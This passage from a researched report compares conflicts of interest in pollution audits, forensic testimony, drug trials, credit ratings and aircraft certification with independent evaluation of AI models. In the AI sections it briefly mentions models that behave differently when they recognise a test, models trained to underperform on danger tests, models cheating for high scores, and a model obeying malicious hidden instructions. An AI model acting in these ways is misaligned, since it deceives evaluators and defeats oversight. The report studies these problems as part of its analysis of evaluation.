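About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. If their readings are capped at the level of the top 1 percent, it shrinks to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

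The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest that accurate reports reduced pollution at these factories because they had reason to fear a penalty. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 percent when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

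### Which parts of the remedy can be separated

Every factory in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks, so the experiment can't show which of them made auditors more honest. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but expects no back-check can keep the extra money, or share it with the factory, and still invent numbers. Back-checks give only a weak incentive if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee is too low to pay for sampling. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test whether the parts depend on each other in this way.

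The evidence on two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. In the reformed group, reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The other group showed no such jump. But every assigned auditor became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed for that group at the new year. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Among factories that still paid their own auditors, reports were more accurate when the audit firm had recently had a client back-checked. A realistic chance of a second measurement may therefore help somewhat even when the client still pays the auditor.

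The study lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken later, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false. Motivated reasoning is harder to catch, because the assessor may believe the result. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) looked for motivated reasoning among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who help American courts judge how dangerous an offender is.

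Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers offered free training in two risk-assessment instruments to experts who would later score case files for $100 each. Three weeks after the training, 108 experts came back and met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He actually worked for the researchers, but only four experts guessed the truth. All the experts scored the same three offenders, and some also scored a fourth.

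One instrument was the PCL-R, a 20-item checklist for psychopathy with a maximum of 40 points and a usual danger threshold of 30. The other was the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. When the scores were compared in random pairs, with one expert from each side as in a trial, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs. Boccaccini said that ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent of pairs.

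The largest difference that Murrie and colleagues found between prosecution and defense experts was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the hiring side had no effect.

The Static-99R scores shifted in the same direction but by less. Prosecution experts gave the higher score by more than two standard errors in 18 to 20 percent of pairs. A forensic psychology blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), reported that the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

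PCL-R scores probably shifted more because the instrument leaves more to the expert's judgement, an explanation Palo Alto University also gives in its guidance on it. Anyone with the file can spot a miscount of earlier convictions, but experts can reasonably disagree about whether a man is "glib" or superficially charming. Each of the 20 PCL-R items is scored 0, 1 or 2, so an expert who gives the client the benefit of the doubt on three of them, by one point each, can produce the whole three-point difference and still defend every score.

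The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of money. The fee was the same whatever score an expert gave, but according to the blog post, the lawyer also hinted at future work if the consultation went well. The experts may have wanted that work, or they may have come to feel part of a team. The experiment also had no group working for the court, so it can't show whether prosecution experts scored too high, defence experts too low, or both.

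The experts were poor judges of their own bias. When the researchers later sent them the scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts.

Real clients also choose their experts, and experts choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for any of the three parties, the prosecution, the defence or the court. Eighteen would work for the defence, with or without the court, but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 would refuse all such cases. Random assignment like Gujarat's stops the client from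 choosing a sympathetic assessor, but it can only draw on people who have agreed to do the work.

Later experiments on hired experts have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's account of sexual abuse was credible. They told each participant, at random, that they were working for the defence, the accessory prosecution (the alleged victim's side in a German trial) or the court. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put significantly more weight on details that undermined the child's statement. The study was a weaker test than the American one because it fell short of the planned 206 participants and paid each person who took part with a voucher worth five or seven euros.

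Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used letters from the hiring side to create an allegiance, which worked in only one set. In another study they cite, experts favoured their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. This finding fits the difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R, and suggests that a clear enough result can override loyalty to a client.

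### Choosing a side before reading the evidence

People can start using evidence selectively while they are still reading it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review an experiment they had published two years earlier with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Nearly a hundred pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver after a collision. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, with a small cash bonus for accuracy, and the pair then tried to negotiate a settlement.

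When pairs learned their roles before reading the file, their predictions of the judge's award differed by about $18,600 on average, with the motorcyclists expecting more. The gap was about $6,900 for pairs who learned their roles only after reading. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others.

Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, so self-interest at that point can't explain the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. A student who knows before reading that he is the driver notices the motorcyclist's mistakes, and later remembers mostly what supports him. The students were playing opponents, though, and nobody had asked them to be impartial. A professional assessor might resist the bias better, although the forensic experts,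 who were supposed to be impartial, didn't resist it fully.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) easily reduced the bias in this setting by asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and failed negotiations fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Similar exercises have done less for people playing expert witnesses. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this changed neither the ratings nor the choice of evidence. An instruction to consider information on both sides also didn't help in one of the earlier studies they review. A developer that asks its own staff to argue the opposite case may therefore get less from the exercise than the negotiation results imply.

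### Whether disclosure protects the people advised

If an interest can distort an assessment without the assessor noticing, one response is to disclose the interest so that readers can allow for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran an experiment with about 150 students and several jars of coins. Some students estimated how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. Others examined the jars closely and advised them. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Some of the estimators with these conflicted advisers learned how their adviser was paid.

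| Adviser's interest | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16.50 | about $14.20 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | about $20.20 | about $16.80 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24.20 | about $18.10 |

The estimators guessed about $6.10 below the advice when they knew of the conflict and about $3.40 below it when they didn't, so disclosure made them subtract about $2.70 more. But the advisers had raised their advice by another $4, so disclosure left them better off and the estimators worse off.

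Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who expect the other person to discount their advice can exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel morally free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned. A later paper by the group, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found support for both reasons. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see it next to unbiased advice.

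Some other experiments have had results more favorable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges studies in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm, but argues that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the argument is plausible, because people find it much harder to correct the advice of a sincere doctor who may be slightly biased than to discount the advice of a known liar.

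In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the developer usually chooses the evaluator, and the public that relies on the report cannot.

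An AI evaluator's disclosure of its interests is a useful warning, but readers can't tell from it how much to correct the evaluator's results. METR, for example, discloses that developers give it free computing, but its results may need no correction at all. The coin-jar results are a reason for evaluators to disclose their test methods and raw results along with their interests, so that readers can check them.

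### What a back-check could and could not measure in AI

The Gujarat reform dealt with quantities that a second person could measure. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditor and the back-checker used the same method, and a chimney far over the limit one week was probably still over it ten days later.

Some AI tests come close to this. A second team can ask a model the same virology questions, count how many hacking tasks it completes from a fixed set, or measure how often a fixed list of harmful requests gets past its safeguards. The team needs the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and the original prompts, software tools, time limits and number of attempts. Otherwise, a difference in scores may show only that the teams ran different tests.

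Chance variation is manageable if the test is large enough. If a model can answer half of a large pool of questions and two teams each draw 200 at random, their scores will differ by more than 10 percentage points only about 5 percent of the time. A developer that repeatedly reported scores 15 points below the back-check would need to explain the gap.

Studies with human participants can also be repeated, but they cost more. A second team could recruit new novices, give half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and compare how well the two groups plan a laboratory procedure. The result would vary with the participants' skill and motivation, so a small study could miss a large bias in the original.

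Back-checks are better at catching misreporting than at catching mistakes that both teams make, such as drawing out too little of a model's ability. Surprise is also less useful for testing AI models than it was in Gujarat, where the researchers sent back-checkers unannounced because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their boilers more gently that day. A model that recognises a test from its content may behave just as well for an unexpected second tester as for the first.

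A second measurement can't settle whether a given virology score means that a model would really help a novice, whether a safeguard will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, whether good behaviour in tests will continue in ordinary use, or how likely people are to lose control of a future system. A second opinion on these questions can show that assessors disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

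Experts can slant their interpretation of a score even when the score itself is hard to manipulate. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. How they reported and interpreted Static-99R scores varied with the side that usually hired them. In AI, the corresponding step is deciding whether a test score crosses a capability threshold. The forensic research suggests that an employer's interest would have most influence on these judgements.

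Random assignment and central payment don't require anything measurable, so a regulator could apply them to assessors who make these judgements. Both measures would remove the assessors' fear of losing a client over an unwelcome conclusion. But the Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether they work without back-checks. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory, while most outside testers of unreleased AI models need the developer's permission to begin. Proposals to copy the Gujarat design for AI would also have to provide for that kind of authority.

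Researchers can measure bias even where nobody can measure the risk. Murrie and colleagues gave the same offender files to experts who believed they had different employers, and compared the scores without knowing how dangerous the offenders really were. Researchers could do the same with a file of AI test results, telling some assessors that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator or a group campaigning to halt AI development had. Another group could read the file before learning who its client was. A consistent difference between the groups would show how much the employer affected the assessments.

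## What paid assessment did in medicine, finance and aviation

The experiments on pollution auditors and forensic experts involved small fees and lasted two years at most. Drug companies, bond issuers and aircraft makers have paid for assessments of their own products for decades, with far more money at stake. But nobody randomly assigned who paid in these industries, so a gap between paid and independent assessments may have a cause other than who paid.

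### Drug trials and the company that sponsors them

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

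Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They couldn't tell whether sponsorship affects findings about harm, because only four papers covered it and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. That gap matters here because an AI risk assessment is a finding about harm.

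The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as soundly as the others and were better at blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

A sound trial can still mislead if the sponsor chooses the comparison. Suppose a new drug helps 60 percent of patients, a placebo helps 40 percent and the best existing drug helps 65 percent. A trial against the placebo would correctly find that the new drug works, but nobody could learn from its data that the existing drug is better. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Sponsors can also influence which questions are studied. The same article describes projects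 funded by the food industry, 40 percent of which dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food.

AI testers can also choose what to compare a model against. A model that helps a novice plan a dangerous experiment looks risky compared with a search engine, but harmless compared with a rival's model that gives the same help. A developer benefits from the comparison with the rival's model and a campaigner from the comparison with the search engine, and both can report their results honestly.

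The main rival explanation is that companies drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials of the promising ones, while a government may fund trials of drugs that are less likely to work. This selection could explain much of the gap in a study of 546 registered drug trials described in *Randomised trials in context*, where 85 percent of company-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes, compared with 50 percent of government-sponsored ones. It could also explain a difference among trials led by non-profit sponsors, where 85 percent had favourable outcomes if a company contributed and 62 percent if none did. Trials of two companies' drugs against each other would be a better test. If each company's trials favoured its own drug under the same conditions, selection of promising drugs couldn't be the whole explanation.

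More recent figures have the same ambiguity. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the company in 92 percent of trials that it funded alone and in about 80 percent of those it funded with others. The difference may have arisen because the other funders restrained the company or because they joined riskier projects.

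*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Studies without company funding reported larger effects. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know whether a drug works, while an academic may gain more from a striking result. Yet company-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others). If the same pattern holds in AI, a developer's internal tests could be more reliable than the conclusions it publishes from them.

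### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these ratings until Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain why the difference disappeared, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

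The average rise was equivalent to S&P moving about one bond in five up by one rating category. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

But a higher rating can be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies give confidential information to the rating agencies they hire. After the switch, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones, and the more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found doesn't rule this out, since weaker companies may have had more to explain in private. An AI evaluator that becomes more reassuring after a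 developer grants it deeper access may likewise be better informed or more compliant, but it is harder to tell which than it was for bonds, where researchers could count defaults.

Credit ratings can be biased even when investors, rather than the rated companies, pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings shifted with their client's investment position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An evaluator funded by donors who worry about AI could face similar pressure to overstate its risks.

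### Ratings of structured debt

The evidence of bias is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers. Investors in the safest layer are paid first, and the bank arranging the deal wants as much of it as possible to carry the top rating, AAA. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and compared the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under a top agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

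In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, 84 percent of the rating agency's adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a deal rated AAA. The agency added the most in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where its model supported an AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the deal and the agency added another 26.8 points.

Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model. Griffin and Tang checked several, including the manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral, and none explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. An unforeseeable housing crash would explain heavy losses in general, but it would less easily explain why the deals with the most generous adjustments did worst. The crash remains a partial explanation, because those deals were also the weakest according to the model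 and might have been hit hardest anyway.

A second comparison, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), is closer to a test of incentives because it covers two departments of the same agency. The ratings department brought in new deals, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs, and the deals it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded. Neither changes in the collateral nor the time between the two reports explained the difference. If the ratings department had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had an AAA layer that failed a key test.

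None of this proves that analysts lied. According to the 2009 draft, securities regulators examined over two million emails and found little evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing messages. Motivated reasoning would produce the same email record, since an analyst who believes an adjustment is justified has no wrongdoing to mention.

Researchers disagree about how competition between agencies contributed to inflated ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that issuers had shopped for the highest rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If the second account is right,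 evaluators can move towards the most lenient standard in their market even when a client publishes every report.

### Enron and the limits on auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work. The scandal put Andersen out of business. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required the lead audit partner to be replaced after five years, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

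Research is mixed on whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on the other work auditors could do for their clients improved audits. The Act also changed inspections, penalties and executives' duties, so an improvement after 2002 can't be credited to any one of these changes. Consulting income gives an auditor more to lose by displeasing a client, but consulting also teaches the auditor how the client's business works. AI evaluators that also sell developers advice or software would pose the same problem.

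### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets its rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, whom the FAA calls authorised representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked for the MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

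Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, which he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't report them to the FAA either. In DeAngelo's terms, these assessors discovered the problem and failed to report it. The committee noted that not all such failures to report broke FAA rules.

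Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later emphasised that 97 percent understood the process for reporting pressure, but that figure doesn't show whether they felt safe using it. Some of their colleagues also had a financial stake in meeting the schedule. Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to it.

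There are good reasons not to blame delegation alone. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, regulators in other countries do the same, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show whether engineers on the FAA's payroll would have felt less pressure. In a separate draft survey of FAA staff, 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report safety issues. According to the committee, FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, but much of it relies on Boeing's own documents.

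After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on its representatives, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the representatives Boeing selects, penalises managers who interfere with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. Boeing still employs the representatives. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law found that retaliation was still possible under Boeing's reorganised system.

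### How AI differs from the three industries

| | Do failures become visible? | How soon? | Does liability follow? | Can a regulator demand the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Partly, because patients may fall ill for other reasons | Often after years | Yes, through lawsuits and fines | Yes, before approval |
| Credit ratings | Yes, through defaults | Months to years | Sometimes, and late | Yes, through inspections |
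| Aircraft | Yes, through crashes | 17 months after the MAX entered service | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI | Break-ins often do, but unrealised dangers don't | From days to never | Largely untested for severe harm | In the EU, yes; US and British testers mostly rely on agreement |

A visible failure doesn't guarantee that a mistaken assessment will be corrected. After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, Boeing and the FAA quickly blamed the pilots. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS only in January 2019, and in a draft it found that Boeing had complied with the rules. A second MAX crashed in March. A developer could similarly blame an AI break-in on a badly configured test when the model was the larger problem. An outsider would need the records to judge that explanation.

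Liability came slowly in finance. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, years after it had collected the fees. Boeing reached its $2.5 billion criminal settlement sooner, in January 2021, less than two years after the second 737 MAX crash. Both companies could afford to pay, but an AI developer might not be able to after a catastrophe.

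The power to demand data helps most when the regulator knows what to ask for. The FAA could have asked for the 2012 simulator result, but Boeing had no duty to volunteer it. Only five of the 409 heavily cited drug trials in the sample had data available to outside researchers. Griffin and Tang could measure how generous the rating agency was because they had its model's output as well as its final ratings. To do the same for AI, a researcher would need a developer's internal test results as well as its published system card.

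## Measurements of funding, disclosure and risk estimates in AI

Outsiders seldom see developers' internal test results, so researchers have mostly counted what is public, such as who funds academics, which test scores companies publish and what they leave out. Most of these counts show association, not cause, and few concern danger directly.

### Company money in AI research

Many of the academics who seem like natural independent assessors have taken money from technology companies. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received company money at some point in their careers. The websites of the other 118 gave too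 little information, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 118 had company funding, to 73 percent, if all of them did.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 58 percent of professors who had published on the ethics of AI (19 of 33) had known company funding, the same share as among all AI professors (48 of 83). Companies therefore seem to have funded AI research in general, without singling out the people most likely to criticise them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that companies can influence which questions ethicists study, because academics who need grants adapt their plans to what funders like. They say they can't prove that companies intended to influence anyone. They also didn't measure what the professors concluded, so their figures show how common the conflict of interest was but not whether funded ethicists were gentler on the industry.

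In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funding sources. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 percent of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51 percent. The company share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year in the data. These figures are lower bounds because authors don't always acknowledge their funders, and a company employee may have no grant to acknowledge.

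Twelve percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. Company funding may have paid for better equipment and brought more attention, or companies may have chosen teams that were already strong. Gnewuch and colleagues also found that company-funded papers cited each other slightly more than expected, which could mean that the researchers form an insular group or simply that they share an interest in large models.

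Later papers can also overstate figures about company influence. Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top AI journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. The number appears to come from Abdalla and Abdalla, who found such ties in 10 of 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*.

Neither team looked at AI safety research separately, so their counts don't show how much of it developers pay for or how much depends on donors who worry about AI.

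### Choosing which score to publish

The selective testing that Skreta and Veldkamp modelled for credit ratings has a close parallel in AI. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and didn't have to publish every score. In votes collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

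Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to measure what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed both the size of the advantage and the charge of favouritism. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and said that any developer could test privately under a policy published in March 2024. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new users voted. It also dismissed a simulation in the paper because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulation is weak evidence in any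 case, since the paper gives the gain both as about 100 points from 10 versions and as about 50 points from 20.

The complaint stands even if the margins of error overlap, because a developer that picks its best score is exploiting that chance variation. The gain from chance alone is modest, though. If the published margins are 95 percent ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average, and new votes would gradually remove that excess. But new votes wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits the leaderboard's voters. LMArena considers that choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that LMArena's first reply had not addressed this point. The public can't see the discarded versions' scores, which would help it judge how good a developer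 is at building useful models.

Developers don't always release the version of a model that earned the advertised score. BusinessGhana reported that Meta had admitted promoting scores for a different version from the one it gave to outside developers.

Both sides of this dispute had something to gain. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models and readers to keep trusting its results.

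The case shows that large developers will run many private tests and publish one score when the rules allow it. It doesn't prove that anyone has cherry-picked results from a test of AI risk, because a leaderboard score measures popularity.

### When a developer owns the test

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this publicly until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on FrontierMath in December. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* on 21 January that OpenAI's critics had used the episode to criticize the company.

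According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was preparing 50 problems as an exception, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, but was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them didn't know this.

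In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the deal, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for openness. OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal, according to The Decoder. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems withheld from OpenAI.

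OpenAI's research chief said on a livestream that o3 could solve over 25 percent of the problems. When Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The gap is therefore good evidence that a headline score can describe a system that uses more computing power than the one customers get, but it does little to show that OpenAI lied or trained on the answers.

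Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to make this information public. Epoch now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems, so it kept a commercial interest in a company whose models it tests.

A similar contract would create a worse problem for a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or virology skill. A developer with the questions and answers to a mathematics test could train its model to do well on them, but a developer with the questions to a danger test could train its model to answer them incorrectly while keeping the underlying ability.

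### Comparing developers' scores with a rerun

Epoch AI has also done something close to a check on developers' honesty. Developers often report their models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the questions itself on eight companies' models and compared its results with the reported scores, in percent correct.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference |
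|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The Mistral score came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. Of the other seven scores, six were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Epoch's margins of error were so wide that its test would miss an exaggeration of less than about 4 to 6 points.

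This record is far better than that of Gujarat's pollution auditors. One likely reason is that anyone can ask a released model the same questions, so a developer that inflated its score by 15 points would expect to be caught. Epoch's dealings with OpenAI give it some reason to want a reassuring result, although it also published the unflattering o3 score.

The comparison covers one test of scientific ability, on which companies want to score well. It can't show whether they understate their models' dangerous abilities or overstate the strength of their safeguards.

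Independent safety measurements are becoming easier to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that most public data on model safety came from developers' own tests, and that the startup Gray Swan had launched a tracker with 17 tests of its own. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a high score in 0.8 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it has developed 12 safety benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. The partnership doesn't appear to have made Gray Swan lenient, since an Nvidia model did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, failing 94.3 percent of the time. To check developers' honesty, someone would still have to compare these results with the developers' own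 results on the same tests.

### Grading companies on openness and safety

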